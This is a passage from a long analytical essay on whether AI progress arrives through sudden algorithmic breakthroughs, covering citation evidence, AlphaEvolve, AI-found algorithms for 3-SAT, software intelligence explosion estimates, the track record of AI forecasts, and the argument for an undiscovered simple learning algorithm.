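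It is doubtful that citation counts reflect the size of each paper's effect. Every field may distribute its citations in a similar way, with the year's best paper getting the most attention whether it is slightly or vastly better than the second best. Hanson recognises this possibility but considers it unlikely without clear evidence that fields differ in how lumpy their progress is. The training-efficiency experiments provide some such evidence. Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with 72% of the gain since the LSTM, a far larger share than one paper could have on Hanson's curve. Even a much lower figure would suggest that citation counts can hide a very unequal distribution of effects.

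Citations also miss research that companies keep secret. And many small advances can have no visible effect until the last one makes a system work, as happened with the first nuclear bomb. Citations to the separate papers would then look ordinary, even though the result was sudden.

Hanson has a better reply to arguments from single striking cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance suddenly, pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go without learning from human games. Hanson answered that one large earthquake should not much change estimates of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. AlphaGo Zero also followed several earlier versions that had each improved a great deal.

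A direct test would use the size of each improvement instead of its citations. The nearest thing to such data is Dario Amodei's description of mostly 1.2-fold gains, some twofold gains and a rare tenfold gain. If a company found twenty 1.2-fold gains, four twofold gains and one tenfold gain, the tenfold gain would account for about a quarter of the total on a logarithmic scale. Progress would then be fairly uneven, but most of it would still come from the smaller improvements. These counts are only a guess, because no leading company has published a list of its gains.

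## AI systems that search for new algorithms

People choose which combinations of techniques to test, and they test them slowly. AI systems can now do both the choosing and the testing for some kinds of algorithm. These systems could cause sudden progress by finding one very large improvement, or by finding ordinary improvements so quickly that they add up within months.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves computer programs by trial and selection (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any version of the first. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly shows a language model a few earlier versions with their scores, and the model proposes new code. The scoring program runs each new version, starting with easy tests to reject bad versions with little computation.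 Promising versions go into a database, which supplies the examples for the next round. The database keeps a varied set of programs because a low-scoring one may contain an idea that helps later.

Earlier systems of this kind mostly changed programs at random. Language models are trained on a great deal of code and research, so many of their proposals probably recombine known techniques.

AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. It also found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made that operation 23% faster. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by only 1%, because the operation took up about 5% of that time. Gemini models had proposed the code, so AI was speeding up its own training, but only slightly. At the 8.4-month halving time for language models, a 1% reduction equals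 about four days of past progress. Halving the training time would take 69 successive 1% reductions.

The system's best-known mathematical result suddenly broke a 56-year-old record, but its effect was also small. The new method multiplies two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. Applying it recursively to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices removes a fraction 1 − (48/49)⁵ of the multiplications, or about 10%.

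### A learning rule found by machine

AlphaEvolve edits programs that people can read. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to find a rule for how other networks should learn from reward. People had designed earlier rules by hand, including temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one.

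In this system, each game-playing program, or agent, chooses actions and produces several lists of predictions, most of which have no fixed meaning at the start. A second network, the meta-network, takes a stretch of play as input and sets targets for the agent's actions and predictions. The agent then adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The meta-network replaces the formula r + γV(s′), which sets the targets in TD learning.

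The meta-network also has to learn. The training program calculates how a small change in the meta-network's parameters would have altered the agents' learning, and therefore their later rewards. It then adjusts the parameters to raise those rewards. Many agents play at once, so a rule that helps in only one game has little influence on these adjustments.

The rule discovered by training on 57 Atari games beat every existing rule on those games. It also beat every published method on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used to discover it, so its advantage was not limited to the Atari games. Finding the rule took about as much play as three ordinary experiments on the full Atari set, which is very little compared with the decades researchers had spent on such rules.

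The meta-network had learned the central idea of TD learning, which is to use an agent's later predictions when setting targets for earlier ones. It also added to this idea, since the agents' other predictions carried information that standard predictions miss, for instance about imminent large rewards. However, people had still decided that there would be predictions and targets, and testing on games takes few resources.

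### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The most sudden algorithmic result found by AI so far concerns 3-SAT, a problem with n on/off switches and a set of rules that each involve at most three of them. For example, one rule might require that switch 5 is on, switch 8 is off or switch 9 is on. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Hundreds of later results relied on this proposal, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

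Two companies' models refuted it at almost the same time. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, after writing 14 million word-pieces. OpenAI posted a paper on its own model's algorithm the next day and announced it on 26 October. Both algorithms even count the settings that obey the rules, in a time of about

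2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. Because √(log n) eventually outgrows log log n, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, and no fixed c can satisfy the hypothesis. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Two refutations within days of each other, after 27 years without one, are unlikely to be a coincidence. The most likely explanation is that both companies' models had recently become good enough and that both companies had tried them on famous open problems. On 6 October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 other problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have attempted more than 3,700. Published case histories of AI methods don't include this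 kind of success rate. A machine can solve many problems even when most of its attempts fail, because it can make thousands of them.

Experts did not foresee this pace. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. Less than five years later, AI was finding proofs itself.

### What the new algorithms combined

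Both algorithms rely heavily on published techniques. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of the two methods in OpenAI's paper with a small puzzle that has three switches and two rules. One rule requires switch 1 or 2 to be on, and the other requires switch 2 or 3 to be on. Five of the eight possible settings satisfy both rules. Because switch 2 appears in both, one can't find this total by counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying.

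The method introduces an adjustable number, T. In place of switch 2, the second rule now uses a blend of (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. Each rule gets a score, which is 1 or 0 when it uses ordinary switches. Multiplying the rules' scores for each setting and adding the products over all settings gives 5 − 2T. At T = 0 this is the desired count, 5. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two easy parts, with 3 × 1 = 3 settings. From the line's value at T = 1 and its slope of −2, the algorithm can work back to the answer at T = 0 without solving the original puzzle directly.

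A large puzzle needs a curve instead of a line, and more dial positions. It also can't be split completely, so its switches are divided into groups linked by a few summaries, such as how many switches in each group are on. The algorithm must try every combination of summary values. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries. Using fewer dial positions means computing more rates of change at each one.

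Most of the tools are old:

| Known technique | Its job in OpenAI's paper |
|---|---|
| Counting through polynomials | Turns the puzzle into a curve |
| Hermite interpolation | Recovers a curve from its heights and rates of change |
| Inclusion–exclusion | Computes the rates of change |
| Sparsification | Splits a puzzle into many with few rules per switch |
| Parity checks from error-correcting codes | Replace the rules in a sharper version |
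| Contraction of tensor networks | Combines small tables of numbers, in the second method |

Impagliazzo and Paturi had developed sparsification with Francis Zane, and researchers had used it for decades to derive consequences from the hypothesis. The new parts seem to be the way the dial changes the rules and a construction that keeps all the costs low at once, which Dias and Lima call the technical heart of the paper. The result is therefore a recombination with one substantial addition, much like AlphaGo or the transformer.

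Anthropic's algorithm uses some of the same ideas in a different way. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how it represents a puzzle as a tensor network, which here is a set of tables in which every pair shares some bits. The algorithm rewrites the network as a sum of simpler networks, merges groups of tables, and applies the same method to the smaller network that results. For general puzzles, it also uses sparsification, inclusion–exclusion and parity checks.

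Part of the difficulty was believing that such an algorithm could exist. Once people knew that the hypothesis was false, two researchers posted simpler proofs within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof a month later. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves.

### Why the speed-up has no practical use

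The formula doesn't specify C, and the exponent shrinks extremely slowly as a fraction of n. With C = 1, the exponent would be 0.71n instead of n for a million switches, and 0.38n for 10⁸⁰ switches, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. If C is 3, both figures triple, and the bound is worse than trying every setting. Dias and Lima calculate that the general bound would then help only beyond about 10¹²⁶ switches.

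The actual constants seem to be much larger. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked through the choices in OpenAI's paper and found that the better of its two algorithms tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules. It therefore saves no time on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory.

The structure of Anthropic's algorithm shows why such numbers are so large. Each extra level of the method multiplies the exponent by about 0.71 but squares the number of tables in the network. Halving the exponent takes two levels, which turn 100 tables into 100 million. Halving it again raises the number of tables to 10³².

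Majdoddin, working with Claude models, found many improvements within days. For puzzles with as many rules as switches, these lowered the number of rules at which the algorithm would beat the best existing ones from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ to about 2⁴²⁰. The algorithm is still useless, since 2⁴²⁰ is about 10¹²⁶. Majdoddin also proved a limit for a class of similar algorithms, which implies that none of them could help on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

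Practical programs already solve many 3-SAT puzzles quickly, because real puzzles have structure that the worst case lacks. The standard method, conflict-driven clause learning, adds a new rule whenever it reaches a dead end, to avoid repeating the mistake. Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), he adds that the result brings nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating such a problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra switches.

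Even the effect on theory was limited. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only algorithms with an exponent of n^(1−ε) or less, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are not that fast, so if the older hypothesis is true, many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis survive with slightly different exponents.

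The refutation was a sudden, largely unforeseen idea that had a large effect on theory but none on running programs. It also exposes a weakness in studies such as Sherry and Thompson's, which would count it as a major advance because they measure algorithms by how their worst-case work grows with input size.

A new matrix multiplication method in OpenAI's earlier release looks more relevant to AI, because training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. It multiplies two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, compared with n³ for the method taught in school. For n = 10,000, that would mean 10⁹ steps instead of 10¹² if both methods had the same constant factors. They usually don't, and earlier methods with exponents below 2.4 never became practical. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving is far less impressive mathematically, but it sped up a real training run.

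### The software intelligence explosion

Small savings could still produce very fast progress if AI systems found them quickly enough. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do every part of AI research. A company with enough computers to train such a system could probably run an enormous number of copies, perhaps equivalent to millions of top researchers. Forethought estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guesses that so many extra researchers could shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

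What happens next depends on a number called r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency therefore grows in proportion to effort raised to the power r, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But on fixed hardware, each doubling also lets twice as many AI researchers run. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

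2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last if r = 0.7, and 18% less time if r = 1.4. In the table, the first doubling takes one month in both cases.

| Doubling of efficiency | Days, if r = 0.7 | Days, if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 25 |
| Third | 55 | 20 |
| Fourth | 74 | 17 |
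| Fifth | 100 | 14 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 300 | 106 |
| Total for a 1,024-fold gain | 1,626 (about 4½ years) | 146 |

The times in the right-hand column shrink so fast that efficiency would become infinite after about 169 days. That can't happen, so r must fall at some point as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

Even in the left-hand column, where progress slows steadily, efficiency rises 32-fold within the first year. By Forethought's rough comparison, that is similar to the current yearly improvement in leading systems from software, hardware and spending combined. In both cases, ordinary improvements would be enough if they were found quickly, without any brilliant new idea.

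Estimates of r come from comparing past efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other fields, its central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard way to find the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve problems such as 3-SAT. Forethought gives the estimates for these other fields less weight because the fields are further from leading AI systems. It also mentions preliminary work suggesting that r for language models is at least as high as for image recognition. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the range for image recognition extends below it.

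### The compute bottleneck

A major weakness of these estimates is that they credit past progress to researchers, who also had more computing power every year. In a software intelligence explosion, by definition, computing power would not increase.

Training-efficiency experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest how large the difference could be, since some of the biggest gains grow with scale. Between 2017 and 2025, better methods made language-model training about 21,400 times more efficient at the budgets developers actually used. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, they would have made it only 155 times more efficient. Forethought converts these figures into doubling times for efficiency of about seven and thirteen months, respectively.

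For a given growth in research effort, r is proportional to the rate of software progress. If fixed computing power would have roughly halved that rate, it would have roughly halved r too, turning an estimate of 1.4 into 0.7, which is the difference between the two columns of the table. This conversion is rough, because the 1.4 comes from image recognition and the halving from language models, but it is enough to show that the evidence for r above 1 is fragile. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain also came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and without it progress at a fixed budget would have been much slower still.

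A limit on computing power would also make good ideas harder to find. Suppose one new method triples efficiency at every scale. Another multiplies it by only 1.2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but that multiplier doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so it reaches 77 at 10²⁴. With 10²⁴ FLOP to spend on tests, an automated laboratory could try a million methods at the small scale or one at the large scale. If it ranked methods by their results in small tests, it would choose the first method over the second. In mathematics, a proof can establish an advantage that appears only on problems too large to run, as it did for 3-SAT. No such proof exists for neural networks, so a laboratory has to train them to find out how well a method works.

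Small tests can show how a method's gain grows with scale. A laboratory could use each promising method to train models at several small sizes and compare how quickly the results improve with size, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. This wouldn't work for a method that has no effect below some minimum scale, as is probably the case for reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

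Software improvements can also ease the bottleneck directly. Forethought argues that they have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments over time. They would also shorten the training of each new generation of AI, which might otherwise take months. This argument is plausible, and it is the main reason to think the number of experiments could grow even if hardware stays fixed. But software improvements help most with methods that can be shown to work in small runs.

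Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress with far more computing power. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale opens up a new pool of useful methods. If an intelligence explosion began when training runs used 10³² FLOP, AI researchers might find many improvements that nobody could have noticed at 10²⁷. Scale dependence would then be a reason to expect more progress rather than less. Nobody can yet test this, whereas the estimate of slower progress at fixed budgets is based on experiments. But that estimate covers only how well models predict text and omits much of the gain from better data and later stages of training, so the true slowdown could be smaller.

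If AI makes ideas easier to produce but not to test, testing and checking become the bottleneck, and untested ideas pile up as they do in Weitzman's model of recombination. A growing backlog wouldn't mean that research had slowed, because a laboratory might be testing more ideas than before but producing more than it can test. AI systems already run some AI experiments, so the backlog in AI research would depend more on the supply of chips than on people's time.

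## Forecasts and surveys of researchers

Even a laboratory with millions of automated researchers would have to test its ideas to find out which ones work, while forecasters have to judge before the test. Their record is the most direct evidence on whether people can foresee a sudden advance, although most predicted when a result would arrive rather than which method would produce it.

### Dating AI by counting breakthroughs

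In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), the mathematician I. J. Good used the history of computers and programs to estimate when advanced AI would arrive. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, eight of which had already arrived. He expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. If he expected it with the last generation, he was allowing roughly five years for each of the remaining five.

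That window closed in 2004, and no one had built such a machine. In a study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) found that in 1962 Good had guessed 1978. Over the next eight years, Good's expected date moved sixteen years later.

One way to forecast when AI will arrive is to multiply the number of breakthroughs still missing by the average time between them. The historical record is at best a guide to the average time, not to the number missing. Suppose historians agree on twelve breakthroughs in sixty years, or one every five years. If those twelve are 80% of what AI needs, three are missing and the expected wait is 15 years. If they are only 40%, eighteen are missing and the expected wait is 90 years. Even if exactly three were known to be missing, the wait could still vary widely. If breakthroughs arrive at random, its standard deviation would be √3 × 5, or almost nine years.

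It is also unclear what counts as a breakthrough. The transformer is one breakthrough if only finished designs count, and several if attention, residual connections and layer normalisation count too. The paper that introduced it was mainly about machine translation, so a historian writing in 2017 might not have listed it as a step towards general AI.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was more cautious in 1977. He thought AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs", in the proportion of "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that this would take between five and 500 years. The range is too wide to be useful for planning, but it's probably a fair statement of what anyone could know by this method.

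In 1961 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components have easily described functions but single components do not. This describes a neural network well. He gave no date, and warned that such a machine might be very hard to invent. Two years later he wrote that he expected little from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He was right about the delay, but it ended mostly because of better training methods, more data and faster chips, not a discovery about nerve cells.

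### Forecasts with known outcomes

The earliest known survey that asked experts when human-level AI would arrive dates from 1972. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. No such machine existed in 2022, so a majority had been too optimistic. More recent forecasters have mostly been too pessimistic.

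Go is the best-known case. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away, but this is hard to score because it's a general impression rather than a probability. The surprise came mainly from the method rather than extra hardware, though two groups had published deep networks for Go in December 2014, which gave specialists some warning.

Better records begin with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. They made their forecasts between June and October, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or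 contests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects; QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The table shows the probabilities that forecasters gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
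|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For Olympiad gold, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, where 1 is the worst score. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

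These four forecasts were badly wrong, but their errors are related, because anyone who underrated language models in general would have got all four wrong. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology. Experts in the same tournament expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The forecasters' errors came partly from underrating the scaling of old methods and partly from missing a new one. Larger models and better training fairly clearly explain most of the miss on MMLU, since language models were already answering most of its questions correctly in 2023, before the first reasoning models. MATH is a mixed case. Writing out intermediate steps and voting among many answers were both public by the time the tournament opened, and both helped. Reasoning models then raised scores further. The Olympiad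 is the best example of a miss caused by a new method, because the systems that reached gold were reasoning models and no such model was public in 2022. Even so, the main ingredients existed, but the forecasters lacked a reason to think that someone would soon make them work together.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

Of the 2026 results, the one in mathematics had the clearest earlier forecast. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the prize problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert answers in LEAP's *Wave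 2* (2025) were 10%, 20% and 60%.

Fourteen months after the survey closed, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The experts' 20% probability for 2030 was close to an estimate that ignores AI. If people solve one problem every 25 years, the chance of at least one solution in five years is 1 − e^(−5/25), or 18%. Many of those who gave low probabilities argued from this slow record.

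How the forecast scores depends on the Clay Institute's rules. The institute recognises a solution only after publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that this rule made success by 2027 almost impossible. He gave a 2% chance of success by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. Under the institute's rules, his 2% will turn out to be a good forecast even though an AI found a proof in 2026. Recognition by 2030 is possible but not certain, because the institute took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution.

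A forecast about a different question avoids some of this confusion. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 17 people answered *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) with a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance before 2030. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work on the Riemann proof, so the proof probably doesn't count as independent. The forecasters could therefore still be right about their question but have badly underrated what AI could do with some help.

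The panel's written reasons are more informative about methods than its probabilities are. Experts with high forecasts mostly thought gradual improvements to language models would be enough, especially alongside tools such as Lean. Many with low forecasts thought AI would need "entirely new architectures", and several suggested systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. The first group was right about the kind of system, since Claude is a language model and wrote the proof in Lean. But Anthropic keeps much of Claude's training secret, and an unpublished training method may have contributed a lot.

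In January 2025, Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half", and some forecasters gave weight to his remark. Reporters later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The first solution involving AI came about 22 months after his remark, slightly later than he had predicted, but it was from a different company and for a different problem.

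### A forecast of the trend itself

In LEAP's eighth survey, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, participants forecast the length of software task that the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The question was not tied to any particular discovery. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates this length, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The estimate for the best model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

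On 8 May METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress expected for the year had happened in under three weeks. A single release can be well above a trend, so this is only weak evidence that the trend had steepened.

The experts' other answer, a date for eight-hour tasks, is odder. The median expert chose 2030, and the median superforecaster 2028. But going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the figure would reach eight hours before the end of 2027. The experts evidently expected the trend to slow down soon after 2026. Perhaps they had good reasons, but their long-range forecasts were more cautious than a simple extrapolation.

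### Whether researchers expect to need new methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its early 2025 report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025). Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling current approaches", or building bigger versions of existing systems, was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. About 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 53% were from North America.

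The panel of 24 researchers who wrote the report pointed to weaknesses in long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for particular events, all of which a new method might address.

The question behind the 76% figure covers every current approach, though the figure is often quoted as a verdict on language models alone. The wording is also vague about what counts as scaling. Reasoning models had been public for only about six months when the report came out, so one respondent could have treated reinforcement learning on checkable answers as a current approach, and another as a new idea that scaling would need. Academics also see less of the companies' unpublished work than company researchers do, so they have less evidence about what present methods can achieve.

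Whether a researcher thinks AGI needs new ideas does not show how quickly they expect progress to happen. Someone who thinks it needs three new ideas might expect them to arrive over forty years. The people who gave the low Millennium Prize forecasts expected slow progress because they thought new architectures were needed. Those who expect a sudden jump also base their view on the need for new ideas.

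In its surveys, AI Impacts has asked researchers more specifically to estimate how much slower AI would have advanced if the previous decade had brought only half as much of one input, such as cheaper computing, training data or progress in algorithms. This is a reasonable way to learn how much researchers think better methods matter on average, but it can't distinguish a single large breakthrough from many small gains.

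The 2026 panel's views on AGI varied widely. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reported the first results when the panel had 339 experts, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

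### Probabilities for finding the right algorithm

A few people have published numerical estimates for the discovery of the missing methods. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, derived one from evolution in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). Erdil takes the brain as proof that a suitable learning algorithm exists, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP as an upper limit on the computation that evolution could have used to find it. By then, AI developers had used a total of perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP. Erdil assumes that the computation needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold interval between the developers' total and the upper limit.

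Erdil expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three tenfold intervals. There are fifteen such intervals between 10³⁰ and the limit, so the chance of success is 3/15, or 20%. Starting from 10²⁶, there are nineteen, so the chance is 3/19, or 16%. Erdil halved the 20% to allow for errors in the model, which gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but argued that the true chance is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

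The result depends almost entirely on the even spread across fifteen orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks evolution wasted most of its computation would put more weight on the lower intervals, while anyone who doubts that computation is the right measure of a search for ideas would reject the calculation. The calculation also estimates only the chance of discovery by a certain date, not the chance that capabilities would jump when the discovery came.

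*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* gives 60% as an optimistic chance that all the fundamental algorithmic improvements needed for AGI will arrive in time. The essay multiplies this by nine other probabilities to get a result below 1%. A commenter asked what the 60% refers to, since later factors also allow for the algorithms failing to work quickly enough. The complaint is reasonable, because if "the improvements needed" already means algorithms that work at an affordable cost, the later factors count the same difficulty twice.

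Neither number is an estimate of a sudden breakthrough. Nuño Sempere's 30% estimate for a large discontinuity in AI is closer to one. Each of the three is the judgement of one or two people, and none is backed by a track record on such questions.

### RAND's two channels

*Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025), considered where improvements would probably come from. It examined how new algorithms had arisen in numerical analysis, operations research and computer science, and identified two promising channels. One is better training data, which developers could create by generating artificial data or pruning existing data. The other is algorithms that learn more from the same data, either because they need less computation than transformers or because each training step achieves more.

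They describe three futures. If developers run short of data, small specialised systems dominate the market. If developers can generate more data but no algorithm uses it efficiently, work on large models continues, but small systems still dominate. Large models become much more useful only if developers can generate more data and have algorithms that use it efficiently.

The first channel has held up well so far. In Patel and Han's experiments, better text accounted for more of the gain than better recipes did, at least for small models, and reasoning models learn from solutions that they generate and a program checks. The second has been slower in the form people most often imagine, a replacement for the transformer, since the leading language models of 2026 are still transformers. Price and colleagues named broad areas without predicting which technique would succeed in them, which is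 probably why their analysis has held up better than many more specific predictions.

### Forecasting a trend and forecasting an idea

Scored forecasts give some support to extrapolating trends. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. These results cover all 38 questions, many of them about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so they don't prove that the trend rule would have done well on AI alone.

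Forecasters also can't extrapolate abilities that have no trend yet. Erdil points out that a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the computer scientist Andrew Ng contained no programming, mathematics, question answering or image generation. A forecaster who extended each line in the table would have missed these abilities, which made AI important in the following decade. For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, Erdil prefers to reason from the computing power and data that a brain needs.

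Forecasts of AGI based on computing power have a mixed record. In 1988 Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing around 2000, both chose the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which also allowed for algorithmic progress, had a median of 2050. Forecasters who roughly agree about hardware growth can therefore differ by decades about when AGI will arrive.

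Successful forecasts of a particular idea are much rarer. The annual State of AI Report has published and graded its predictions since 2018. It lists among its best that transformers would move into computer vision and that open reasoning models would rise quickly. The report selected these successes itself, so they don't show how often its predictions are right. In both cases the method already worked somewhere, and the forecasters predicted that it would spread. Shannon's description of a machine that did not yet exist was broadly right, but he could not have predicted that AlexNet would appear in 2012.

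## The argument for an undiscovered simple algorithm

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends the simple core hypothesis, the view that general intelligence rests on one fairly simple learning algorithm that has not yet been found. Steven Byrnes thinks the brain runs such an algorithm. Once researchers work it out, he expects AI based on it to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years. By superintelligent, he means able to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

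### From the cortex to a missing algorithm

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes takes this uniformity as a sign that the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and learns vision, language and reasoning from experience.

For readers who doubt this, Byrnes has a fallback argument about the whole brain. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet humans, using this one brain design, invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to survival on the African savannah.

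The next premise is that current AI can't do what this design does. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without a research project to make it possible. Byrnes's main test is harder, requiring an AI to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. He expects language models will never do this, even with better training and tools.

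So a different and more capable learning algorithm must exist, and nobody has found it. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories to explain the layers of the cortex, but the theories contradict one another, and simulations based on them do nothing useful.

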